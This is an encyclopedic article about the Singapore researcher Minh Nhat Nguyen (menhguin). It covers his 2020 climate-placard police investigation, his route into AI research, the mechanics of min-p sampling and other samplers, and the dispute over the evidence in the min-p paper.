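# Minh Nhat Nguyen (menhguin): career, research and public views

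## Education, campaigning and the route into AI research

Minh Nhat Nguyen is a Singapore-based AI researcher who goes by "menhguin" online. He is best known for *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), a paper by Nguyen, Baker and colleagues that introduced min-p sampling, a rule for choosing the next word when a computer program writes text. It was the 18th highest-scoring submission to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues for machine-learning research, and the organisers chose it for an oral presentation, which few papers get. In their critique, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) cite both facts to show how much weight the field had put on the paper's evidence. They re-examined that evidence and reached different conclusions.

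A language model (often "large language model", or LLM) is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. People who run models on their own machines can also change the sampling rule, which determines how a model picks tokens, so a new rule can spread among them without any company's approval.

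Nguyen first made the news at 20, over a cardboard sign, and little in his early public life pointed towards AI research.

### The placard photograph

Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement founded by the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg, had barely reached Singapore by early 2020. According to an AFP story in Malay Mail (2020), students there had held no mass strikes, though one group had organised an online strike in March 2019 and more than 1,700 people had attended a permitted climate rally that September. When the pandemic began, Thunberg asked supporters to avoid crowds and post photographs of themselves with signs instead.

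Nguyen and an 18-year-old woman took up the idea by creating Instagram and Twitter accounts for a Singapore branch and asking others to send in similar pictures, Coconuts reported in *Singapore duo investigated for taking Greta-inspired climate photos*. This report is the best outside support for Nguyen's description of himself as a co-founder of Fridays for Future Singapore. The civil-society alliance CIVICUS, in its entry on Singapore, treats the pair's photographs as the country's first school-strike actions, so it must not be counting the 2019 online strike.

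The woman posed outside ExxonMobil's office on 13 March 2020. Nguyen's picture went up on 22 March and showed him holding a placard that read "SG is better than oil". He stood in front of a community club and a neighbourhood police centre in Toa Payoh, according to Mothership's *Police investigating 2 S'poreans, 18 & 20, for protesting with climate action*. On Instagram he explained that the slogan meant Singapore's safety was worth more than oil money, or that the country could move beyond oil. His caption had cited the development of Jurong Island, where much of the petrochemical industry is located, and a S$100 billion budget for adapting to climate change.

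Under Singapore's Public Order Act, one person in a public place can be a "public assembly" if they are there to support or oppose somebody's views or to publicise a cause. Such an assembly needs a police permit everywhere except Speakers' Corner, in Hong Lim Park. Police received a report about the woman's photographs and came across Nguyen's while looking into hers. At the start of April they announced that they were investigating both people, that neither had applied for a permit, and that officers had seized laptops and mobile phones. AFP reported that the maximum fine for organising an assembly without a permit was S$5,000, while Coconuts reported that the two faced a fine of S$3,000.

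The fullest account of what happened to Nguyen is an Al Jazeera article that SEARCA, a regional agricultural research centre, reposted. Police questioned him, escorted him home, took his laptop and phone, and dug through a dumpster outside to recover the cardboard sign. Nguyen told Al Jazeera that he had only posed for the picture and left. The police declined to comment. Nguyen wrote in an Instagram post, which Coconuts reproduced, that he spent ten hours at the police station, and later articles repeat that figure. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but the police have confirmed only the investigation and the seizures.

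Nguyen's protest stayed in the news because of the civil rights activist Jolovan Wham. On 28 March, Wham stood at Nguyen's spot in Toa Payoh in solidarity, holding a piece of cardboard with a smiley face drawn on it, and posted a photograph online. The authorities knew Wham far better than they knew Nguyen, from earlier convictions and pending cases, and charged him in November. The absurdity of the smiley face drew foreign coverage, including the South China Morning Post's *Singapore charges activist Jolovan Wham for holding up a smiley-face sign*, which described Nguyen as the climate campaigner whose sign had prompted Wham's. Singapore's High Commission in Canberra defended the law in a statement to Australian radio, arguing that even a one-person protest can cause disruption or escalate.

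### Two claims in a forum biography

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good using evidence and argument, Nguyen writes that Singapore adopted all of the group's demands after "arrests + 1 year of campaigning". He lists the demands as net zero emissions by 2050, an $80 carbon tax and fossil fuel divestment.

The word "arrests" goes beyond what news outlets and rights groups reported. CIVICUS Monitor's *Civic space restrictions continue unabated in Singapore despite COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that police questioned Nguyen and took his devices. Amnesty International's *Singapore* (2020), a November statement condemning the authorities, describes the two climate activists as facing "police questioning", though an arrest would have strengthened its criticism. Global Voices' *Singaporean activist who staged a solo protest with a 'smiley' placard charged*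 (2020) reports that police summoned them, confiscated their phones and opened an investigation. Ten hours in a station and a police escort home may well feel like an arrest, and Nguyen may have meant no more than that. But none of these organisations reported that either activist was arrested or charged, or how the investigation ended, so it is safer to say that police questioned and investigated Nguyen.

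The claim about policy is harder to assess because it is partly right. Singapore moved in the direction the group wanted. In 2022 the government committed to net zero by 2050 and set out a plan to raise its carbon tax to between S$50 and S$80 a tonne by 2030, so Nguyen's $80 is the top of a range. His claim about divestment is vaguer, since he does not specify whose holdings he means.

The Singapore chapter's campaign may have added some pressure for this, but the order of events doesn't show how much. The government already had a carbon tax when Nguyen was photographed with his placard in March 2020. A month earlier, it had announced that it would halve its peak emissions by 2050 and aim for net zero some time in the second half of the century. SG Climate Rally, which organised the 1,700-strong gathering of 2019, was pointing out that this fell short of net zero by 2050. Students at Yale-NUS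 College had been campaigning for divestment since 2017. The demands therefore had other and larger backers, some of them earlier, and the government was acting before the chapter did anything visible.

Nguyen indirectly answers this in a forum comment about activism in general. He argues that activists put up with years of dismissal, and when opinion finally shifts, everyone treats the new view as obvious and forgets who did the work. The complaint is fair, and it means that if activists get no credit, that is only weak evidence that they had no influence. But the same argument applies equally to the other people who were asking for the same policies.

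### Student sites, Nonlinear and the turn to AI

Nguyen is the only source for the work described in the rest of the biography. He writes that he developed a student forum with more than 300,000 active users and a study site with more than 25,000 users, and that he founded an education reform campaign "with the Singapore Ministry of Education". He gives no names or dates for these projects in the biography. "Active" can mean several things on a forum, and "with" could mean either that the ministry was a partner or that the campaign negotiated with it. In a comment, he also says he worked at some start-ups and a business consultancy.

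In August 2022 Nguyen posted a long essay for effective altruists, arguing that social relationships are a neglected factor in wellbeing. Around then or not much later, he was a Platform Development Intern at Nonlinear, an effective altruist organisation that starts and funds projects meant to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Nonlinear became the subject of a public dispute in 2023. He credits himself with proposing two of its projects, though he adds in a footnote that the Nonlinear team had the same ideas at the same time and they all worked on them together. The first, Superlinear, was a site offering prizes for work on problems that effective altruists care about. The second, the Nonlinear Emergency Fund, offered small sums to people whose grants had fallen through when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which helps to date the internship.

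The same profile lists Nguyen as an undergraduate but gives no subject or university. It is undated but probably from about 2023. The descriptions "intern" and "undergraduate" may be out of date, since Nguyen seems to have left the biography unchanged as the account grew. An early copy shows 331 karma, the forum's running score of votes, and a later copy, which includes a post from October 2023, shows 785 with the same biography.

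At that stage, Nguyen mostly planned to do outreach. His list includes video content, digital marketing, a Model United Nations scheme, a consultancy on policy for AI-generated content, and an AI safety counterpart to Fridays for Future. Tools for AI safety research come near the bottom, grouped with tools for job-hunting, and he does not mention experiments on language models. In the comments he says he "made the jump" from climate to AI risk, and he thinks that a close friend who cares about the subject, or an active community around it, is enough to persuade others to do the same. He had himself sent about five people to introductory courses on effective altruism and AI safety. This is the record of an organiser and publicist, and a good one if the user numbers are right. He moved into technical research soon afterwards, and *Turning Up the Heat* first appeared in July 2024.

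### Apart Research and the co-authors

Apart Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, seems to have made the move possible. It runs hackathons, short contests, usually over a weekend, in which small teams attempt a piece of AI safety research from scratch. Its fellowship then takes on promising people and projects and helps turn the projects into papers. Fellows work remotely and part-time over some months, with advice from more experienced researchers, help with managing the project, and support with computing costs and getting to conferences. Doctoral students get most of this from their universities. Nguyen appears to have had an idea but no laboratory, and for someone in that position the fellowship is a substitute for roughly the first year of a research degree.

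The conference version of the paper lists Nguyen under Apart Research but does not date the fellowship, which must fall between the Nonlinear internship and ICLR in spring 2025.

Clement Neo, the other author listed under Apart, has worked on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Andrew Baker and Andreas Kirsch are listed as independent researchers. Kirsch's doctoral work at Oxford dealt with how a learning system should choose the examples it learns from. Allen Roush was at the company Wand.ai. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv listed both Wand.ai and New York University, and was known for earlier work applying information theory to neural networks. The first author was probably among the least experienced of the group in academic research. Roush and Shwartz-Ziv have continued to work together on how models write. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning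 papers, lists them, Samuel Paech and Judah Goldfeder, but not Nguyen, as co-authors of a 2026 ICLR paper on removing repetitive patterns from model output.

In May 2025, Nguyen also wrote a paper with Pradyumna Shyama Prasad on overconfidence in language models that debate each other.

### Affiliations since 2025

RAGEN, an April 2025 paper by a large team about training language models to act as agents, lists Nguyen's affiliation as Singapore Management University. The overconfidence paper, from a month later, lists it as "Independent". This change doesn't show that he graduated in between, because the university affiliation could mean he was a student, an employee or a visitor, and he may have done the second piece of work outside the university. Neither paper shows what he studied or when he finished.

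The name also makes misattribution easy, because it is common and appears in several forms. The paper gives it as "Nguyen Nhat Minh", with the family name first in the Vietnamese order, while the conference proceedings, which include the same work (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025), give "Minh Nguyen". Another researcher called Nhat-Minh Nguyen has also been at Singapore Management University, and there is a Nguyen Nhat Minh at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. A matching name on a publication, even with a matching university, is therefore not enough to attribute it to this Nguyen.

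The campaigner and the researcher are the same person, and the handle menhguin is the more reliable evidence of this. Coconuts reproduced the 2020 post about the placard from the Instagram account @menhguin, under the name "minh nhat nguyen". The Effective Altruism Forum biography describes the same climate campaign and links to a page under that handle. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, the account menhguin belongs to "Nguyen Nhat Minh", who has claimed three papers there: the one on min-p, RAGEN and the one on overconfidence.

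As of June 2026, that account listed Nguyen's interests as "AI Safety and funny memes" and did not list an employer. No dated source gives his current role.

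## How min-p sampling works and who made it

### From scores to a choice of token

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The software running the model then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax. Temperature (τ) comes in at this point, because the software divides every score by τ first. If z_v is the score of token v, then

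P(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ exp(z_w / τ)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Temperature (τ) changes the ratios between tokens' probabilities but not the tokens' ranking. At τ = 1, the model's original ratios stay the same. At τ = 2, the ratio between two tokens shrinks to its square root, and at τ = 3 to its cube root, so a token that was 1,000 times more likely than another becomes only 10 times more likely. Lowering τ below 1 increases the ratios until the top token has nearly all the probability.

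Basic sampling draws from the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Nearly all of them are wrong at any given step, and though each is very unlikely, their combined probability can be significant. A mistake also harms the text that follows, because the model has to continue from it. High temperature makes mistakes more likely. To reduce this risk, most samplers remove the unlikely tokens before drawing.

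Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, so with k = 50 it keeps 50 even when only one word makes sense. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), by Ari Holtzman and colleagues, introduced top-p sampling, under the name "nucleus sampling", to deal with this. They observed that most of the probability tends to be spread over anywhere from one token to about a thousand, depending on the context, so no fixed k suits every step. Top-p keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, often 0.9. It works less well at high temperature, because when the probabilities are nearly flat, it has to keep a huge number of tokens to reach 90%.

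### The min-p rule

Min-p sampling sets its cutoff by the top token alone. The paper's first version, by Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), *Min P Sampling*, gives the procedure, which comes to four steps:

1. Find p_max, the probability of the likeliest token.
2. Multiply it by p_base, a fraction that the user chooses, to get a threshold.
3. Keep token v if P(v) ≥ p_base × p_max, and discard the rest.
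4. Divide each remaining probability by their total, so that they sum to 1 again, and draw from them.

Users mostly set p_base between 0.05 and 0.1. With p_base at 1, the rule keeps only the top token (and any exact ties), and as the value approaches 0, it becomes basic sampling.

One of the paper's two examples is a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "reflection, and dispersion of". The table gives percentages for six tokens.

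| Next token | τ = 1 | τ = 3 | τ = 3, min-p 0.1 | τ = 3, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 98.25 | 34.41 | 80.9 | 38.18 |
| sunlight | 1.29 | 8.12 | 19.1 | 9.01 |
| water | 0.10 | 3.44 | cut | 3.82 |
| sunshine | 0.06 | 2.89 | cut | 3.21 |
| a | 0.05 | 2.71 | cut | 3.01 |
| moisture | 0.05 | 2.70 | cut | 3.00 |

At τ = 3, "light" has a probability of 34.41%, so with p_base = 0.1 the threshold is 3.441%. Min-p keeps "sunlight", which is well above the threshold, and drops "water", which is just below it at 3.44%. "Light" and "sunlight" total 42.53%, and dividing by that total gives them probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps all six tokens and at least a dozen others, because the six add up to only about 54%. It would then pick something other than "light" or "sunlight" more than half the time.

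The other example is a story in which a woman with a blade hisses a threat. It breaks off after "The battle that ensued", which many words could follow. At τ = 3 the most likely next word, "was", has a probability of only 11.9%, so the threshold drops to 1.19% and min-p keeps all seven listed tokens, down to "seemed" at 2.3%. Nguyen and colleagues comment that min-p and top-p hardly differ here. That is true of the listed words, but judging by the rescaled figures, min-p kept about 64% of the total probability and top-p about 91%. Min-p must have kept some 20 to 30 tokens, and top-p considerably more.

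Min-p at 0.1 is also not equivalent to top-p at 0.9, even though the two settings add up to 1. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 has a threshold of 8%, so it keeps only the first and discards the remaining 20% of the probability.

### The same rule on raw scores

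Min-p looks simpler still when written in terms of the scores. Dividing both sides of the rule by p_max gives P(v) / p_max ≥ p_base. The sum at the bottom of the softmax is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

exp((z_v − z_max) / τ) ≥ p_base

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

z_max − z_v ≤ τ × ln(1/p_base)

A token therefore stays if its score is within a certain distance of the top score, and that distance is proportional to the temperature. For p_base = 0.1, it is about 2.3 at τ = 1, 4.6 at τ = 2 and 6.9 at τ = 3. Min-p at 0.1 and τ = 3 keeps the same tokens as min-p at 0.001 (0.1 cubed) and τ = 1. A user who raises the temperature to get more variety among the plausible words also loosens the test of what counts as plausible, perhaps without realising it.

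In the story, min-p at 0.1 would keep only "was" and "lasted" at τ = 1, but 20 or more tokens at τ = 3. In the rainbow sentence, "sunlight" scores about 4.3 below "light" and enters the pool at roughly τ = 1.9. "Water" scores about 6.9 below "light", which puts it almost exactly at the cutoff at τ = 3. By τ = 3.4, the pool would include "water", "sunshine", "a" and "moisture". The paper's clean result depends partly on the choice of temperature, although top-p would still do much worse than min-p at 3.4.

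In *Top-nσ*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) published a version of this derivation that uses scores already divided by the temperature. They concluded that, despite its claimed adaptiveness, min-p performs "a static truncation in the logits space". They are right that the distance doesn't depend on how confident the model is, but the number of tokens within that distance varies from step to step, which is what Nguyen and colleagues mean when they call the method dynamic. Min-p's more serious limitation in practice is probably that the distance grows with temperature.

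Nguyen has since helped to measure that growth. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (November 2026), Roush, Nguyen and colleagues counted the tokens each sampler kept while ten models wrote long texts. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the median number of tokens kept grew from 1 to 14 with min-p at 0.1, and from 2 to about 90,000 with top-p at 0.9, the method min-p was meant to replace. The paper again lists Nguyen under Apart Research.

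Applying min-p before temperature stops the growth altogether. The pool is then the same as at τ = 1, and temperature only shifts probability within it. Three widely used packages for running models, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, apply temperature first by default, while a fourth, llama.cpp, applies min-p first. The 2024 paper recommended applying temperature first because it gives the user more control, and warned that applying min-p first constrains diversity. Roush and colleagues found that applying min-p first preserves the quality of its output at high temperatures, so Nguyen's later work favours the order that the 2024 paper advised against.

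### Min-k sampling

Other researchers changed the rule instead of the order. Tang and colleagues' sampler, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the top score. Dividing all the scores by the temperature, τ, scales the standard deviation and the distances from the top score equally, so the pool stays the same at any temperature. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that the standard deviation mostly reflects the thousands of irrelevant tokens, and argue that a good cutoff should depend on the few at the top.

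Their method sorts the scores from highest to lowest and looks for a "semantic cliff", a sharp drop between one token and the next. For each position i it computes

w_i = (l_i − l_(i+1)) / (R × i)

where l_i is the i-th highest score and R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the vocabulary. Dividing by i gives more weight to drops near the top. The sampler cuts at the position where w_i is largest. A fallback can enlarge the pool when the scores are almost flat and there is no clear cliff: it sets a minimum size equal to a small constant divided by R, rounded down.

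Temperature doesn't change Min-k's cutoff, because dividing every score by τ divides both the drop and R by τ, which leaves w_i the same. The fallback depends on R alone, so it would change, but the published algorithm computes everything from the raw scores and applies temperature last. Any sampler run in that order, including min-p, has a pool that temperature doesn't change. Min-k differs in that its cutoff would hardly move even if temperature were applied first.

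Ding and colleagues presented min-k at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Its stability is a drawback on the story prompt. On the published percentages, the drop from "was" to "lasted" is about 2.0, and the next drop counts for only 0.2 after halving. Min-k would therefore cut after "was" and write "was" every time, at any temperature, even though the sentence could go many ways. The practical benefit is also limited. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, points out that in Ding and colleagues' tests on school maths problems, the samplers' results differ only above temperature 2, well beyond the usual defaults of 0.6 to 1.0.

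### Who did what

According to the paper's contribution statement, Andrew Baker, not Nguyen, conceived min-p and spread it among hobbyists. Nguyen started and planned the paper, wrote most of it and coordinated the group. He also ran the tests of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Clement Neo supervised. The first version lists Nguyen, Baker and Neo as equal contributors and Andreas Kirsch as the fourth author. Allen Roush and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv joined later.

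A discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub is consistent with this account. In November 2023, kalomaze (2023), in *Min P style sampling*, asked the maintainers of Hugging Face Transformers to add the method, explaining "I made Min P" because of flaws in top-p. Kalomaze is evidently Baker's online name, since Nguyen later introduced himself there as a co-author of "kalomaze's research paper". One of the flaws was that top-p can drop a good word. If the most likely token has a probability of 90.1% and the next has 9%, top-p at 0.9 keeps only the first. Min-p at 0.1 would also narrowly drop the second, because the threshold is 9.01%, but min-p at 0.05, the default kalomaze proposed, would keep it.

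Li, Holtzman and colleagues had already used min-p's rule in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which was published at a conference in 2023. Their "adaptive plausibility constraint" keeps a token only if its probability is at least α times that of the most likely token. They set α to 0.1.

They used it for a different purpose. Contrastive decoding runs a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" one, and looks for text that is much more probable under the expert than under the amateur. On its own, that comparison can favor nonsense. In one of their examples, the fragment "NetMessage" had a probability of about three in a billion under the expert but an even smaller one under the amateur, so it got the highest contrast score. The constraint removes such tokens before the comparison. In their first version, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish min-p from contrastive decoding on the grounds that contrastive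 decoding relies on an auxiliary model. Min-p does work differently, since it needs only one model and draws at random from whatever passes the test, and this made the rule far easier to adopt. But the first version does not mention that the test is the same. Kalomaze's request doesn't mention contrastive decoding either, so Baker may well have arrived at the rule independently.

### Into the software

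Hobbyist software adopted min-p well before there was a paper about it. llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, added it in a code change titled *samplers : Min-P sampler implementation*, which credits kalomaze and turns the method on by default at 0.05. According to kalomaze, vLLM, ExLlamaV2 and text-generation-webui also had it by the end of November 2023.

Hugging Face was harder to persuade. A maintainer who posts as gante liked the idea but replied that adoption elsewhere did not make a method good. Gante added that the library had included samplers with published results that hardly anyone used, and asked for data, ideally from a blind test of human preferences, offering computing power to run one. Kalomaze agreed to compare min-p with top-p at four pairs of settings, and the discussion then stopped for four months.

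Nguyen revived it in April 2024 with results from GSM8K. His first comparisons used p_base = 0.9, which almost nobody uses, and he said he had spent only about four hours on adjustments. He then asked what people used, learned from a hobbyist chat server that it was 0.05 or 0.1, and posted a new graph showing a smaller lead for min-p. He considered a large human preference ranking outside the project's scope. By then gante had accepted the case, calling the tests "the sort of data I was looking for".

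Nguyen was new to the library and preparing for an internship at Hume AI, so gante wrote the code. Nguyen reviewed it and warned that users might be confused because min-p's values run in the opposite direction to top-p's. Transformers added min-p on 9 May 2024, about two months before the paper appeared. Nguyen and colleagues later listed Ollama, SGLang, SillyTavern and several other projects as offering it, although the number of people using it is disputed. They also say that min-p does not belong to any institution.

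## The dispute over the evidence for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues won their high review scores and oral presentation at ICLR 2025 with four kinds of evidence: benchmark scores, ratings by people, stories judged by another model, and figures on programmers' adoption of min-p. The challenge began with a Stanford PhD student who, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, spent three months trying to improve on min-p and decided he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to show. In *Turning Down the Heat*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then examined all four kinds of evidence and concluded that none showed min-p to be better than older methods.

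Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. There is solid evidence that min-p works better than top-p when a user raises the temperature and changes nothing else, but very little that it beats other sampling methods when all of them are well tuned.

### Benchmark scores

On Mistral 7B, min-p scored 26.34% on the GPQA science questions at τ = 2, against 6.47% for top-p. On the GSM8K maths problems at τ = 0.7, an ordinary setting, top-p was slightly ahead, with 36.09% to min-p's 35.18%. The GPQA gap means less than it seems to, because guessing among the four options scores 25% and Mistral 7B's best result in the paper was 29.18%. With min-p the model could still choose an option at τ = 2, which it usually couldn't with top-p, but neither method made it much more accurate than guessing.

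A stronger model gives a clearer picture. These are the GSM8K scores (in %) that Nguyen and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Sampler | τ = 0 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 2 | τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.91 | 81.50 | 75.21 | 10.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 84.91 | 83.24 | 80.36 | 48.37 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Min-p 0.05 | 84.91 | 83.32 | 80.44 | 67.25 | 32.15 | 0.08 |
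| Min-p 0.1 | 84.91 | 82.87 | 82.18 | 75.44 | 52.08 | 2.50 |

At τ = 2 the model can do almost nothing with top-p, and with min-p at 0.1 it still solves half the problems. But it solves far more at τ = 0, where it always takes its top token and the sampler makes no difference. The best min-p score at any temperature was 85.06%, and the best top-p score was 84.91%. (The paper gives a smaller Llama model exactly the same min-p 0.1 scores at τ = 1.5, 2 and 3, which is probably a copying slip. The min-p 0.05 scores differ between the two models and show the same pattern.)

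Schaeffer and colleagues objected that a sampler whose developers try more settings has more chances of a high score. They ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-trained form, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p, using about 6,000 hours on A100 chips. To make the comparison fair, they drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler, kept the best score, and averaged over 150 repeats. The sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p scored highest for the other three.

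Nguyen's group replied that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied that format from the group's own public notebook, but they reran the sweep with the standard one. In the rerun, min-p led on two models, the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A note accompanying the code of Schaeffer and colleagues reports an error in how the testing software formats prompts for those two models, so these wins may be weak evidence for min-p.

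The sweep is good evidence about well-chosen settings, at least for school maths. It doesn't measure performance at high temperatures, because it keeps only the best score, which nearly always comes from a low temperature.

Min-p's lead at high temperature also depends on the top-p setting it is compared with. In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues report that Mistral 7B at τ = 2 solved 30.4% of the GSM8K problems with top-p at 0.5 and top-k at 10 combined, and 30.8% with min-p at 0.3. With min-p at 0.7 it solved 40.7%, but that setting removes most of the variety that people raise the temperature to get, because it keeps only tokens whose probability at τ = 1 is at least about half that of the top token.

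One of the group's tests addresses unequal tuning, and the critique doesn't discuss it. Andreas Kirsch tested 20 configurations each of min-p and top-p on GSM8K and measured accuracy and how varied the correct answers were. Min-p offered better combinations of the two. This is the most direct support for the paper's main idea, though it covers one small model and one set of maths problems.

### Ratings by people

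For the first human study, Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write short stories at three temperatures. At each temperature they used a "low diversity" setting (top-p at 0.1, min-p at 0.2) and a "high diversity" one (top-p at 0.9, min-p at 0.05). Paid participants read three stories per configuration and scored them from 1 to 10 for quality and for how different the stories felt from each other. Of the 70 participants, 16 failed the attention checks, leaving 54.

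The participants also rated stories from basic sampling. These ratings made up a third of all the scores, but the group left them out of the version reviewers read and did not disclose the omission. Schaeffer and colleagues found them in the group's public data, and Nguyen confirmed what they were. The group added them to the results table in March 2025, after the review had ended. The omission mattered because basic sampling beat min-p on both measures in the low diversity setting at τ = 1 and τ = 2.

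The reviewed version also claimed that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings". It based this on a single paired t-test, which checks whether an average difference is larger than chance would produce. The test pooled all the temperatures, both diversity settings and both measures.

A pooled test can show that min-p scored higher on average, but not that it scored higher in every setting, because a large lead in one setting can raise the average. Judging by the published averages, min-p led top-p by 3.2 points in the low diversity setting and by 0.4 in the high one, so about nine-tenths of the pooled difference came from the low setting. Top-p was set to 0.1 there, a value few people would choose for stories. At 0.1 it rarely departs from the model's top choice, so its stories were probably near copies of each other, and readers gave them about 2 out of 10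 for diversity. Nguyen publicly told the critics that the low settings "were quite experimental".

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked only at the high diversity setting and ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with each of two other sampling methods on two measures at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests at the 0.05 level and in two at the stricter 0.01 level. Because running more tests raises the chance of a false positive, they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. After the correction, only min-p's quality score against basic sampling at τ = 3 remained significant at the 0.05 level, and no result was significant at the 0.01 level.

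That is enough to rule out the word "consistently", but it doesn't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, which looks more like a small advantage than none. Neither side's tests can settle the matter, because every participant read the same three stories for each configuration. The tests measure how reliably people preferred those stories, and three more from the same sampler might have scored differently. Nguyen and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling each diversity score a "point estimate".

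The two sides also read the participants' written comments differently. The original paper reported that people often found min-p's stories more coherent and creative. The critics sorted the comments by hand and counted more people who preferred basic sampling than who preferred min-p, which was only slightly ahead of top-p. The November 2025 version of the paper says only that the feedback "provided varied perspectives".

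### The second human study

Nguyen's group responded with a new study. They generated the stories with vLLM instead of Hugging Face Transformers, compared top-p at 0.9 and 0.95 with min-p at 0.1 and 0.05, and told participants to penalise incoherence. Each configuration now had one full-length story instead of three short ones, so "diversity" could no longer mean how much stories from the same configuration differed.

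The gap between min-p and top-p widened at high temperature. At τ = 1, min-p at 0.1 scored 7.57 for quality, basic sampling 7.43 and top-p 6.67. At τ = 3, min-p at 0.1 scored 5.80 and top-p at 0.9 scored 1.23. Even with min-p, raising τ from 1 to 2 increased diversity only from 6.97 to 7.10, while quality fell from 7.57 to 7.50. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p's clear wins come at temperatures where its own scores are lower than they could be, so somebody who wants the best story has no reason to use those temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues now accept that absolute quality can be lower at high temperatures than at the best low-temperature settings, but they still consider coherence at high temperatures min-p's core advantage.

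They attribute the weaker contrast in the first study to Transformers applying temperature after the cutoff. This can't be the whole explanation, because basic sampling has no cutoff and so isn't affected by the order, yet its quality score at τ = 3 fell from about 6.8 in the first study to 1.0 in the second. The stricter instructions may account for some of the drop. The first study's "basic" stories may also have had a hidden filter, since Transformers has long kept only the 50 most likely tokens by default. If so, both sides' comparisons with basic sampling in that study are unreliable.

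The critics also dispute the diversity score of 7.80 that the results table gives min-p at 0.05 and τ = 2. They calculate 5.80 from the group's public data, but the November 2025 version still has 7.80. The lower score seems more plausible, because 7.80 would be the highest diversity score in the study, beside a quality score of only 6.03. Either score is far above top-p's 1.37. But the same setting scored 6.63 at τ = 1, so 5.80 would mean that the higher temperature made the story less diverse rather than more diverse.

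### Stories judged by a model

The group also used AlpacaEval, a test in which one language model judges pairs of texts written by other models. A small model, OpenChat 3.5, wrote the stories, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each sampler's stories with those from basic sampling at τ = 1. A score of 50% is a tie. The reviewed version omitted the models' names and the margins of error, which the later version includes.

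Schaeffer and colleagues object to the fixed baseline because a judge might prefer top-p to min-p in a direct comparison even if min-p beats the baseline by more than top-p does. They also found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling.

Their most serious charge here is selective reporting. At τ = 1, the paper reported a score of 52.01% for min-p but left out a lower score of 50.14% from another setting, and it reported 50.07% for top-p but left out a higher score of 50.43%. Nguyen and colleagues say they chose to compare min-p at 0.05 or 0.1 with top-p at 0.9 or 0.95 throughout the paper. That explains why they left out the 50.43%, which came from top-p at 0.98, but top-p at 0.95 had scored 50.22%, which was also higher than the figure they printed. The November 2025 table uses 50.43%. All these scores have margins of error of about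 3.7 points either way, so min-p and top-p were tied at τ = 1 whichever scores the group picked.

The better result for min-p is 56.54%, at τ = 1.5 with min-p at 0.1. It was the highest score among 39 runs, and repeating it with a different random seed gave 52.86%. The two runs suggest a modest improvement on basic sampling at τ = 1. Top-p at 0.9 won only about 2% of its comparisons at τ = 1.5. The main table lists 53.18% for basic sampling at that temperature, which is odd because basic sampling has even less protection against bad tokens than top-p. The full list of results contains no such run.

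Nguyen's group later ran another test with GPT-4o as the judge, three story prompts and two small models. With Mistral 7B, min-p and top-p both scored 5.56 out of 10 for creativity at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 2, min-p fell to 3.44 and top-p to 2.70.

### Adoption figures

The reviewed paper claimed that more than 54,000 repositories (software projects) on GitHub used min-p, and that together they had 1.1 million stars, which are roughly bookmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues counted about 453,000 stars across eight leading language-model projects. When they asked about the method, Nguyen's group said they had searched GitHub for "min-p", a search that also finds a lot of unrelated code. The group removed both figures from the final conference version.

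According to the critics, three of the four reviewers praised the method's adoption, as did the area chair, who oversaw the reviews and quoted the 54,000 figure. The final version dropped the earlier figures and reported instead that Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, which all offer min-p, together have more than 350,000 stars, and that 290,000 repositories depend on Transformers. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to publishing a book and then taking credit for the library. The comparison is fair, since most people who install Transformers never use min-p.

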